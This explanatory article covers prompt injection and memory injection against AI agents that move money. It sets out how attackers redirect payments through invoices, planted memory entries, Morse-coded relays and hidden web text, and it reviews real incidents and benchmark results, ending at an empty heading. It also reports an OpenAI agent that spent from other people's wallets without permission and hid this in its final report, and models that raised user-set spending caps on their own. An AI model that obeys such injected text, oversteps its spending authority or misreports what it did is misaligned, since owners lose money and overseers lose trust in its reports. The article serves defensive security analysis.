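# Prompt injection and untrusted context in financial agents: keeping memory, documents and data feeds from authorising payments

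## What does a financial agent read before it signs a payment?

A financial agent is a language model with tools that can propose or start payments, trades or other transactions. Before it proposes anything, it reads its owner's request, documents, notes from earlier sessions and prices from outside services. Everything the model receives before it decides is its context, and strangers can write some of it. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow the instructions of the text's author instead of the user's. In a chatbot the result may be only a bad answer, but in a financial agent it can be a payment to the wrong account. If the payment is made on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, it usually can't be reversed.

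*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 agent only gives advice. A Level 1 agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A Level 2 agent executes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. At Level 3, people set only goals and constraints.

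Suppose a company with a Level 2 agent holds $200,000 in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers aim to keep worth a dollar each. An employee tells the agent to pay the $4,800 December invoice from Northwind, a supplier. An attacker wants the agent to send the money to another account.

### The loop and the context

An agent's model only produces text, and ordinary software does the rest in a loop. The software sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a piece of structured text that gives the name of a tool and the values to use. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back. InfoQ (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where both the tool calls and the model's reasoning go back into the prompt for the next round. The prompt therefore grows with the conversation, and a single turn can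 include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. An agent that pays invoices can run on the same kind of loop.

For the Northwind payment, the loop might run four times. The agent searches the mailbox for the invoice, looks up earlier payments to Northwind, fetches the current price of the stablecoin, and calls the transfer tool with an address and an amount. The full text of the invoice is still in the prompt when the agent makes the fourth call, so a sentence in the invoice, which the agent opened to check the amount, can affect where the money goes.

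Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, write the context at time $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is external data such as web pages and the replies of other services, $k$ is fixed knowledge, and $h_t$ is the stored history of past interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given the context, and the agent takes the most probable one. The action then changes the context for the next round. (In practice many systems sample from the probabilities instead of taking the top choice. The same context can then produce a payment on one run and a refusal on the next, which is why researchers report attack success as a rate.)

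An attacker in this scheme adds some text $\delta$, of limited size, to the context. The aim is to make an action probable that would not have been legitimate in the original context. Patlan and colleagues identify three places where the text can go:

- In direct prompt injection the attacker types it to the agent, so it enters $p_t$.
- In indirect prompt injection the attacker puts it in data that the agent will read, so it enters $d_t$.
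- In memory injection the attacker plants false entries in the history $h_t$, where they can affect later sessions.

The scheme includes no attack on $k$, though Patlan and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoning the document collections that models search. The border between $p_t$ and $d_t$ depends on the agent's job. If the owner has told an agent to answer replies on social media, they count a stranger's reply as external data, even though the stranger is in effect talking to the agent.

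### Why the model cannot tell who is in charge

The formula has four separate slots, but the model receives their contents joined end to end as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers insert tags that label each part with a role. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony message format gives the system role the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. An invoice that arrives through a mailbox tool should therefore carry the least authority of anything in the prompt. But the model has to learn to respect this order, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

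Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of the roles. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only what the tags contributed. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with all tags removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's. The result therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags.

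They found the same pattern when text under a tool label was written in a user's style, as when an invoice contains a sentence that sounds like the employee. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. That is a correlation, but another of their tests provides evidence about cause. When they paraphrased injected passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. These passages imitated the model's reasoning, not a user's commands, and the exact rates are specific to the models tested.

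David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reached a similar view by looking at system design in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately, so that it never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Researchers try to train models to distinguish instructions from data, or to highlight which text is data, but David C sees these methods as additions to a technology that doesn't inherently make the distinction. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection.

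### What signing does

A model that accepts a false instruction still only produces text. Money moves when the transaction is signed, meaning that a cryptographic key or a bank credential authorises it.

On a blockchain the key is a large secret number. Wallet software computes a signature from this private key and the exact contents of a transaction, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes one digit of the amount or the address afterwards, the check fails. The computers on the network verify that the signature is valid and that the account has the funds. They cannot check why the owner wanted to pay or where the address came from. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls this kind of authority a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has the private key, or can get a transaction signed with it, controls the money. By contrast, the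 access key to an ordinary web service usually covers a limited set of operations, and the provider can cancel it.

Bank and card payments work differently because an institution has to carry out the order. The customer proves their identity with a password, a device or an access credential, and the bank then changes its own records. It can cap the amount, hold the payment for review or refuse it. Afterwards, a victim can contact the bank, which can ask the receiving bank to return the money, and card networks have procedures for disputes. None of this is certain to work, and instant transfers are especially hard to recall.

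A blockchain transfer doesn't go through a bank. Algithami explains that once the network has finalised a transaction, nobody can reverse it without breaking the agreement among the computers that makes the ledger reliable. The recipient could send the money back, but a thief won't. Stablecoins are a partial exception because some issuers can freeze the tokens at a given address, but this helps only if the issuer acts before the thief exchanges them for something else. The Northwind payment therefore has to be correct before the agent signs it.

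### Hiding the key is not enough

One precaution is to keep private keys away from the model, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, does this by having the system manage the keys and plugins carry out the transactions. But as Patlan and colleagues point out, an attacker can still deceive the model into calling a plugin, which takes an address and an amount and signs the transaction. An attacker who can steer that call can direct the payment without having the key.

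Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare's engineers gave a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write to any file in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user, who could not have overwritten the billing file directly, entered its name. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

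Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the system, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are single objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would have had no effect.

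The agent is in the same position as the compiler. The attacker supplies only an address, and the company's key supplies the authority to send money there. If anything, the agent is worse placed, because a programmer can rewrite a compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but a language model receives the owner's wishes and the attacker's in the same stream of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement.

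### The attacker and the Northwind payment

The attacker in this threat model can write to at least one source the agent reads. They may know how the agent works and may try many times. They do not hold the key, have not broken into the company's computers, and cannot change the model or the software around it. This excludes a variant that Patlan and colleagues include, in which an insider or intruder edits the agent's stored memory directly.

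Under these assumptions a piece of context is untrusted if someone other than the account owner could have written or altered it. Applied to the Northwind payment:

| What the agent reads | Part of the context | Who could have written or altered it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request to pay Northwind's December invoice of 4,800 dollars | Prompt | The employee, through the company's own login | Trusted |
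| The company's standing instructions to the agent | Fixed knowledge | The company | Trusted |
| The invoice, a file attached to an email | External data | Northwind, or anyone who can send the company email | Untrusted |
| A note of an earlier payment to Northwind, with an account | History | The agent, from text it read in an earlier session | Untrusted |
| The exchange-rate feed for the stablecoin | External data | The feed's operator, or anyone who can distort the price it reports | Untrusted |

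An untrusted item may be perfectly genuine. Most invoices are. The trouble is that the agent cannot establish this from the text alone.

The request contains the supplier's name and the amount but no account number, so the agent has to get the account from the invoice or the note, both of which are untrusted. An attacker only needs to put a false account number where the agent will look for it, because the employee has already asked the agent to pay Northwind. The price feed can do harm without containing any instructions. At a price of $1.00 per token the agent sends 4,800 tokens, but at a false price of $0.50 it sends 9,600.

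### Integrity

Computer security has a name for the property at stake here. Confidentiality concerns who may see information, and integrity concerns who may change it and what those changes can affect. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under its strict policy, now usually called the Biba model, a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may write only to data at its own level or below. If a program $s$ reads $o_1$ and writes to $o_2$, then

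$$il(o_2) \le il(s) \le il(o_1)$$

where $il$ is the integrity level. The same holds at each further step, however many programs pass the information along, so nothing can travel from a low level to a higher one.

Let $o_1$ be the invoice and $o_2$ the payment order. The order has to be at a high level because it moves the company's money, while the invoice is at a low level. The inequality cannot hold, so the strict policy forbids the agent from reading the invoice.

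MITRE also describes a low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Our agent could then open the invoice but could no longer write the payment order. The report acknowledges that this is awkward, because the level only ever falls and a program can lose the access it needs to do its work until someone restarts it. David C repeats a similar suggestion for language models, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the information it is processing. A third option in the MITRE report, the ring policy, restricts only writing and leaves each program to check what it reads. An agent that relies on its model to spot bad invoices is in a similar position, and the model cannot reliably tell an invoice from an instruction.

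If one program both reads the invoice and writes the payment, these policies either stop the agent from paying or leave the company dependent on the model. Commercial bookkeeping had a solution that the military models lacked. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had served the defence establishment's need for secrecy but neglected businesses' need for integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes records only through a fixed procedure that keeps them consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone.

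In an accounts department, one clerk might enter Northwind's invoice while another maintains the list of suppliers' bank details. Payments go only to the account listed for the supplier, so someone who forges an invoice can deceive the first clerk but can't change where the money is sent.

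## Have agents that held real money been robbed this way?

At least one agent that held real money has been robbed this way. On 4 May 2026, an attacker posted a coded message on X and received 3 billion tokens from a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without anyone stealing a private key. Some of the other cases that press reports often group with this theft involved a stolen login or a software error, others were tests without real money, and one still has no agreed cause.

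### Grok and Bankr

Bankr is a trading service that takes orders in plain language, including orders posted publicly on X, and carries them out on a blockchain called Base. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok answers people through its own X account, so it had a wallet too. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

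This arrangement had already gone wrong in March 2025, when an X user asked Grok to name a new token and Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* describes how Bankr's bot created that token and 16 others. DRB's market value briefly passed $40 million. The developers then stopped the bot from responding to Grok. Coinlive's *Bankrbot blocks Grok after it accidentally launches 17 memecoins* quotes an interview in which the founder explained that Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet."

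By May 2026 the bot was responding to Grok again. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a membership token for the Bankr Club, which widened the wallet's rights to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, with other formatting tricks mixed in.
3. Grok translated the message in a public reply, which came out as a plain English order to Bankr's bot to send tokens.
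4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

Sources differ on how the membership token reached the wallet. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there, while BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. DEV Community's *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a blog post by a company that makes an AI prompt scanner, quotes a statement from Bankr's bot that also mentions a gifted membership. People can usually send a token to a blockchain address without the owner's consent, so if the token was a gift, the attacker expanded the wallet's rights before messaging Grok.

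The original message is no longer on X, so its exact wording is uncertain. The transfer is recorded on the public ledger, and Bankr's team attributed it to prompt injection.

Grok did roughly what a chatbot is supposed to do when given a puzzle. The damage came from the bot's rule for recognising its owner, which relied on the account name. Because the attacker's words came from the right account, they reached the bot in what Patlan and colleagues call $p_t$, the slot for the user's own request. But anyone on X could influence what that account posted, so its name was poor evidence of what the owner wanted.

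The company paying Northwind could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds a second assistant that summarises emails from suppliers and passes requests to the payment agent under the company's login. A request in a stranger's forged email could then reach the payment agent as if it came from the company.

### The loss and the dropped safeguard

CryptoSlate puts the value of the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto at roughly $150,000 in one place and $174,000 in another. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. According to 0xDeployer, 80 per cent of the funds came back and the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. That would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing. However, an article reposted by the exchange MEXC says that all the funds were returned to Grok's wallet in other cryptocurrencies.

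Some reports described the missing fifth as an informal reward for finding a flaw, but the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details. The recovery therefore depended on identifying the thief, and one who had hidden his identity better might have kept everything.

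The March 2025 block on Grok's replies would probably have stopped the transfer. 0xDeployer said that the developers had built it to keep one language model from injecting instructions into another, but left it out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block. The DEV Community post instead claims that the membership token got around a block still in force, which conflicts with what 0xDeployer said.

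Blocking one account is a narrow defence because an attacker could look for another chatbot to repeat the message. Bankr's documentation also describes a read-only mode and lists of permitted recipients, either of which could have stopped the payment regardless of what the bot had read. But if nobody at xAI administered the wallet, it's unclear who would have enabled these controls.

The DEV Community post lists an earlier theft of about $330,000 from the same wallet in March 2025. Its only source for this is a secondary outlet, and its writers found no account of the event from Bankr. ForkLog attributes that month's block to the accidental tokens.

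### The breach of 14 wallets

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and new tokens, and promised to repay all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that the total was unconfirmed and that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, traced $440,000 to three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

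Yu Xian blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, which would make this a second injection. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, credits that explanation to a reply from the bot's own X account. The account posts both company announcements and automatic replies, so a language model may have written the explanation, rather than someone who had investigated. The Merkle also describes instructions in Morse code, though that detail may come from the theft of 4 May.

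One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, suspected stolen keys. The attacker took the ether from his wallet but left other tokens, and Allred said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to create new wallets with fresh recovery phrases on a clean device and to check their computers for malware. This advice is more consistent with Allred's theory, because these steps help against a stolen key but do little against a bot that follows the wrong person's instructions. However, a cautious company might give the same advice before it knew the cause.

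The injection theory also doesn't fully explain how the attacker reached so many wallets. Bankr ties each wallet to an X account, so an order from Grok's account should move only Grok's money. The attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the other wallets, and Yu Xian's explanation doesn't identify one, so the cause remains unresolved.

### Losses with other causes

AIXBT is an automated commentator on cryptocurrency markets with its own wallet. On 18 March 2025 an attacker reportedly got into the dashboard its operators used to control it and queued two prompts telling it to transfer 55.5 ether. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at about $106,200.

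The attacker did use prompts, but sent them through the operators' own dashboard. The software treats anyone with that access as the owner, so an attacker who has it doesn't need to confuse the model about whose instructions to follow. Northwind's threat model excludes this kind of break-in. The missing control was secure access to the dashboard, and AIXBT's team responded by moving its servers and changing its access keys.

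A case from February 2026 is harder to classify. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a public persona, held a large amount of a token called LOBSTAR. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, saying that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, then worth about $250,000, but he got only about $40,000 for them because there were few buyers.

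The man's story persuaded the agent to give him tokens, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave so many. The agent's builder, Nik Pash, blamed a tooling error that had forced a session to restart. The DEV Community post suggests that the agent may have misread the token's decimal places, which would have made the gift about a thousand times too large. The man received much more than he had asked for, so most of the loss looks like an accident. A check on the size of the transfer could have caught the mistake.

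In November 2024, an agent called Freysa lost real money in a contest that invited players to talk it into paying out. Its instructions prohibited it from approving any outgoing transfer, and 195 players paid rising fees to try to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded. In it, the player claimed to be starting a new administrative session, said that the function for approving transfers was for incoming money, and then offered to contribute $100. The agent called the function and paid out the prize of 13.19 ether, about $47,000. This was direct prompt injection, carried out with the organisers' consent. Freysa's one rule existed only as a sentence in the prompt, so a player could get the money by changing how the model interpreted that sentence.

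### The AgentKit disclosure

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offers developers a toolkit called AgentKit for building agents that control wallets. In April 2026 the security researcher x402warden described a weakness in the toolkit in *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026). The researcher built an agent similar to Coinbase's introductory example and ran it on a test network. When a message told the agent to send a tiny amount of test currency to an address the researcher had chosen, the agent sent it without asking anyone to confirm.

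The researcher says Coinbase validated the finding, rated it medium severity and paid a $2,000 bounty. The researcher thought the rating was too low because the same agent could also log in to other computers and grant token approvals. An approval lets another address withdraw tokens later without a new signature from the owner. If the company's agent signed an unlimited approval while paying Northwind, the attacker could take the whole $200,000 instead of the $4,800.

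The published disclosure reports no theft from a real user. It does show a serious weakness: there was no confirmation step between the model's decision and the signature, so nothing further would have stopped an injection that the model followed. But the researcher's program put the instruction in the user's message, where an order to send money may be legitimate. The example, though called an injection, therefore leaves open whether the model would follow the same instruction inside an invoice or a web page.

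### Web pages that tell agents to pay

By early July 2026, criminals were publishing web pages that instructed AI agents to make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from Zscaler, describes a site that posed as documentation for Python software. Its operators filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error might find it. They used off-screen text and data meant for search engines to tell the agent that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether to a fixed address, and the site would then display a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options.

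Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it against the site with 26 different language models. The agent had no spending limit, and the test used no real funds. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 22 did not, but over time such a site can still take money by deceiving a minority of its visitors.

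Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish that the campaigns caused financial losses, although an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that they did. The pages show that criminals were trying the method, and the sandbox shows that it could work on some models, but neither shows that an agent in use lost money. The attacker's address had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier scams.

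A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official address. When Zscaler gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. An agent with a forged Northwind invoice and nothing to compare it with would be in a similar position.

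### Reports from autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had spent cryptocurrency without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The model was updating a trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. When it couldn't get them free, it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known and spent from one of them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* adds that the search produced 362 addresses and that the model's final report omitted where the money came from. The tokens had little or no real value. The accounts describe no outside attacker, so this is a case of an agent exceeding its authority to finish a task rather than of prompt injection.

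Both problems appeared in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten models raised spending caps the user had set. According to a Thai summary, HeadTopics' *วิจัย AI Agent ขยายวงเงินคริปโตเอง 9 ใน 10 รุ่นไม่ปลอดภัย*, the researchers used a Circle wallet with a cap of one cent a day, and the models raised it without prompting from an attacker. Only Claude Opus 5.5 left the decision to a person.

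The researchers then planted fraudulent emails in the agents' mailboxes and asked the agents only to summarise their mail. Five of the ten raised the cap and sent money to the attacker. The wallet confirmed a change of cap by emailing a one-time code, which an agent with access to the mailbox could read. In its instructions, Circle warns users not to give an agent that access, but an agent that collects invoices by email needs it.

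### Confirmed injections, losses and missing controls

Only the Grok theft is both a confirmed injection and a robbery.

| Case | Was it prompt injection? | Real money lost | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Yes, according to Bankr | $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | The old block on Grok's replies, and a limit on recipients |
| 14 Bankr wallets, May 2026 | Disputed | At least $170,000 by one report | Unknown while the cause is open |
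| AIXBT, March 2025 | No, the attacker took over the dashboard | About $106,200 | Secure access to the dashboard |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Partly persuasion, partly a software error | About $250,000 | A check on the amount |
| Freysa, November 2024 | Yes, in an open contest | About $47,000 in prize money | A transfer rule outside the prompt |
| AgentKit, disclosed April 2026 | Test with a directly typed instruction | None shown | Confirmation before signing |
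| Fake software documentation, July 2026 | Yes, attempts on live web pages | None shown | A spending limit, absent by design in the test |

None of the real losses in the table came through an invoice or a stored note. Patlan and colleagues redirected transfers by planting false memories in ElizaOS, but only on a test network. Public cases may be a biased sample. Anyone could watch the Grok theft on X and on the ledger, but a company whose agent paid a forged Northwind invoice would see an ordinary payment to the wrong account. It might record the loss as invoice fraud without checking what the model had read.

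## How does a false memory redirect a later payment?

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. For an agent to know in December how it paid Northwind in November, ordinary software has to save a record of the November session and put it into the December prompt. An attacker who gets a false statement into that record can redirect a payment weeks later, without sending anything on the day the agent pays.

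### Storing and retrieving history

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe storage and retrieval as two operations. If $t$ counts sessions, the software updates the memory $M$ at the end of each one:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including the user's request, the agent's tool calls and everything the tools returned. At the start of the next session, the software searches the memory for entries relevant to the user's new prompt $p_{t+1}$ and adds them to the context as history:

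$$h_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, p_{t+1})$$

The update $U$ may save the whole transcript or use a language model to condense it into a few facts. The search $\rho$ often returns the entries closest in meaning to the new request.

If a memory update saves a sentence from a stranger's email, that sentence can later appear among the agent's own notes, with no sign of where it came from unless the software has recorded its source.

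### The attack on ElizaOS

ElizaOS agents can talk to many people on several platforms at once. The framework saves all their conversations in one external database and loads recent entries into the prompt, regardless of who wrote them. This lets an agent remind an online community of what its members decided last week, but one user's words can also affect another user's transaction.

Patlan and colleagues first tried a simpler attack, replying to an ElizaOS agent on X and asking it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent did so on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, and then on the main network with real ether. The researchers next put tags around outside text and told the model to treat everything inside the tags as data. This stopped the attack, so they targeted the agent's memory instead.

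They sent the agent one long message on the chat platform Discord that began with thanks and ended with a question about flowers. The lines in between imitated the format of ElizaOS's stored history and included a forged order from an administrator to send all transfers to one address, a forged reply in which the agent agreed, and a forged example of the agent obeying. The agent answered only the question about flowers, but the software saved the entire message.

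Someone then asked the agent on X to send 0.001 test ether to a different address. The software loaded the forged lines as history, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address. Its public reply named that address and called it the right account. An attentive user could have noticed the change, but the transfer went through without further confirmation. Patlan and colleagues also illustrate a version that is harder to notice. A user asks the agent to copy someone's trade, and a planted memory entry makes it borrow heavily to do so. The agent's reply mentions only the copied trade.

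This is indirect memory injection, because the attacker sent an ordinary chat message and the agent's own software saved it to memory. In direct memory injection, the attacker edits the database. Patlan and colleagues tested direct injection on an ElizaOS plugin for Cosmos, a family of blockchains. They inserted an instruction, written as if a user had said it, to replace the recipient of every future transfer. When a user then requested a transfer to a specific recipient on a test network, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address instead.

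Better passwords and access controls can keep an intruder out of the database, but they don't stop the Discord attack, because the software that saves the message is authorised to write there.

### Why a genuine payment helps the attacker

An attacker may not need to forge anything. Patlan and colleagues found that none of their prompt-based defences on X stopped a stranger's request for money if the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel. They report this as an observation, without a success rate.

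Their explanation is that ElizaOS adds successful transactions to the context. A model that sees a similar transfer go through earlier is less likely to treat the new one as suspicious. Many agents rely on this effect by design, retrieving past cases as worked examples so that they handle the next case the same way. But the record of a transfer shows only that somebody asked and the agent paid, not that the next person who asks has the same authority.

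### A false note about Northwind

Suppose that in November the attacker, posing as Northwind, emails the company to say that the supplier has changed its account. The employee asks the agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. This task involves no payment, so a check on payments does not block it. At the end of the session, the memory software condenses the transcript and saves a note with Northwind's supposed new account.

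In December the employee asks the agent to pay the $4,800 invoice. The request mentions Northwind, so the search returns the note. The genuine invoice still shows the old account, but the note suggests that Northwind forgot to update its invoices. If the model accepts this, the agent sends the money to the attacker.

The agent then saves a record of the payment. The record is accurate, because the agent did pay that account for a Northwind invoice, but in January the record will make the false note look more credible. Yang and colleagues call this kind of spread "propagation" and found it in all five memory systems they tested. If the company later deletes the November email and the original note, the payment record will still point to the attacker's account.

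The note is a statement about a supplier, the kind of information an accounts agent should remember. Because it contains no command, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may let it through.

### CrAIBench

To measure how often planted memories work, Patlan and colleagues created CrAIBench. They built it on AgentDojo, an existing test suite for prompt injection, and added a simulated memory. It contains 135 multi-step tasks with 564 injections, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 injections, which are mainly for testing small models. The multi-step tasks cover three environments:

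- Chain has 25 tasks, such as transferring tokens or locking them up to earn rewards. Its 50 injections are blunt and specific to the task.
- Trading has 78 tasks, such as checking a price and placing an order. Its 390 injections are more persuasive and fit many different tasks.
- DAO/NFT has 32 tasks that involve votes in online organisations or unique digital tokens. Its 124 injections include the most manipulative ones.

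An attacker uses an injection to try to make the agent change a detail of the requested action, replace the action or add another. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker achieved the goal. In one published run, a user asked an agent to buy twice as much ether as in the last trade. The attacker had planted a false memory that security policy required selling 5 ether into a "safe" account first. The agent made the sale, bought the 6 ether the user wanted, and reported both as successes.

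The researchers tested four models with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The default prompt contained no general security advice. The secure prompt warned about risky instructions in memory and tool results, and the confirmation prompt required the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three also marked retrieved text as data. Pooling the published multi-step results across environments gives these attack success rates:

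| Model | Prompt injection, all prompts | Memory injection, default | Memory injection, secure | Memory injection, confirmation | Memory injection, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 93% | 92% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 95% | 77% | 48% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 78% | 64% | 46% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% | 55% |

Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most advanced reasoning model in the test, but memory injection succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time.

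The confirmation prompt made memory injection succeed less often, but it also made some agents nearly useless. Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 68 of the 78 trading tasks under the default prompt but only 2 under the confirmation prompt, presumably because there was nobody to approve the transactions. The prompt also did not guarantee confirmation, because some injected memories claimed that the user had already approved the action. In the DAO/NFT environment, GPT-4o-mini followed 89 per cent of planted memories under the confirmation prompt, slightly more than under the default one.

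Patlan and colleagues conclude that subtle injections get past defences that stop blunt ones. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 only partly support this. Under the confirmation prompt, the model followed 18 per cent of the planted memories in Chain and 60 per cent in DAO/NFT. Under the secure prompt, it followed more in Chain (48 per cent) than in DAO/NFT (31 per cent).

They also tested three prompt-injection detectors, with GPT-4o as the agent. The best, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed around half of the planted memories. DataSentinel caught the fewest and raised false alarms on 40 per cent of harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that these detectors look for commands, whereas a planted memory resembles an exchange the agent has already dealt with.

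Additional training worked much better than a security prompt. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included brief reasoning that led to the correct action. Training cut the attack success rate from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent, while a security prompt alone cut it to 55.4 per cent. The trained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

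However, this test used only the 31 single-step tasks. The 1.7 per cent is 2 successes in 121 attempts, and the injections were similar to those in the training data. The result doesn't show how the model would do on a longer job, such as finding an invoice, looking up earlier payments and then paying, or against an attacker who adapts to the training.

### How much of the gap comes from memory?

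CrAIBench's software puts the false memory straight into the prompt, after a line that introduces it as a summary of past plans and actions, so storage and retrieval succeed every time. The 55.1 per cent therefore measures only how often the agent acts on a false memory it has already received, not whether an attacker can plant one.

The comparison with prompt injection also changes the message role along with the source of the text. In the published run, the false memory arrives in a user message directly after the genuine request, while data from tools arrives under the tool role. A model trained to rank users above tools may follow the user message more readily, whether or not it contains a memory. The difference in role may explain only part of the gap, since role tags had little effect in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

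The wording around the attacks differed too. The core text was identical, but the prompt injections wrapped it in an announcement of an important message, addressed to the model by name. This wrapper had worked best in AgentDojo's earlier tests. Under the default prompt, it succeeded about 75 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 2 per cent on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The drop could mean that the newer model had learned to recognise this style of attack, in which case a less familiar wrapper might have worked better.

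A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same role and wording. The existing comparison shows that these models often acted on false memories, but not that memory is inherently more dangerous than a document. The set-up is still realistic for agents like ElizaOS, which load unverified history into the prompt.

### Plan injection

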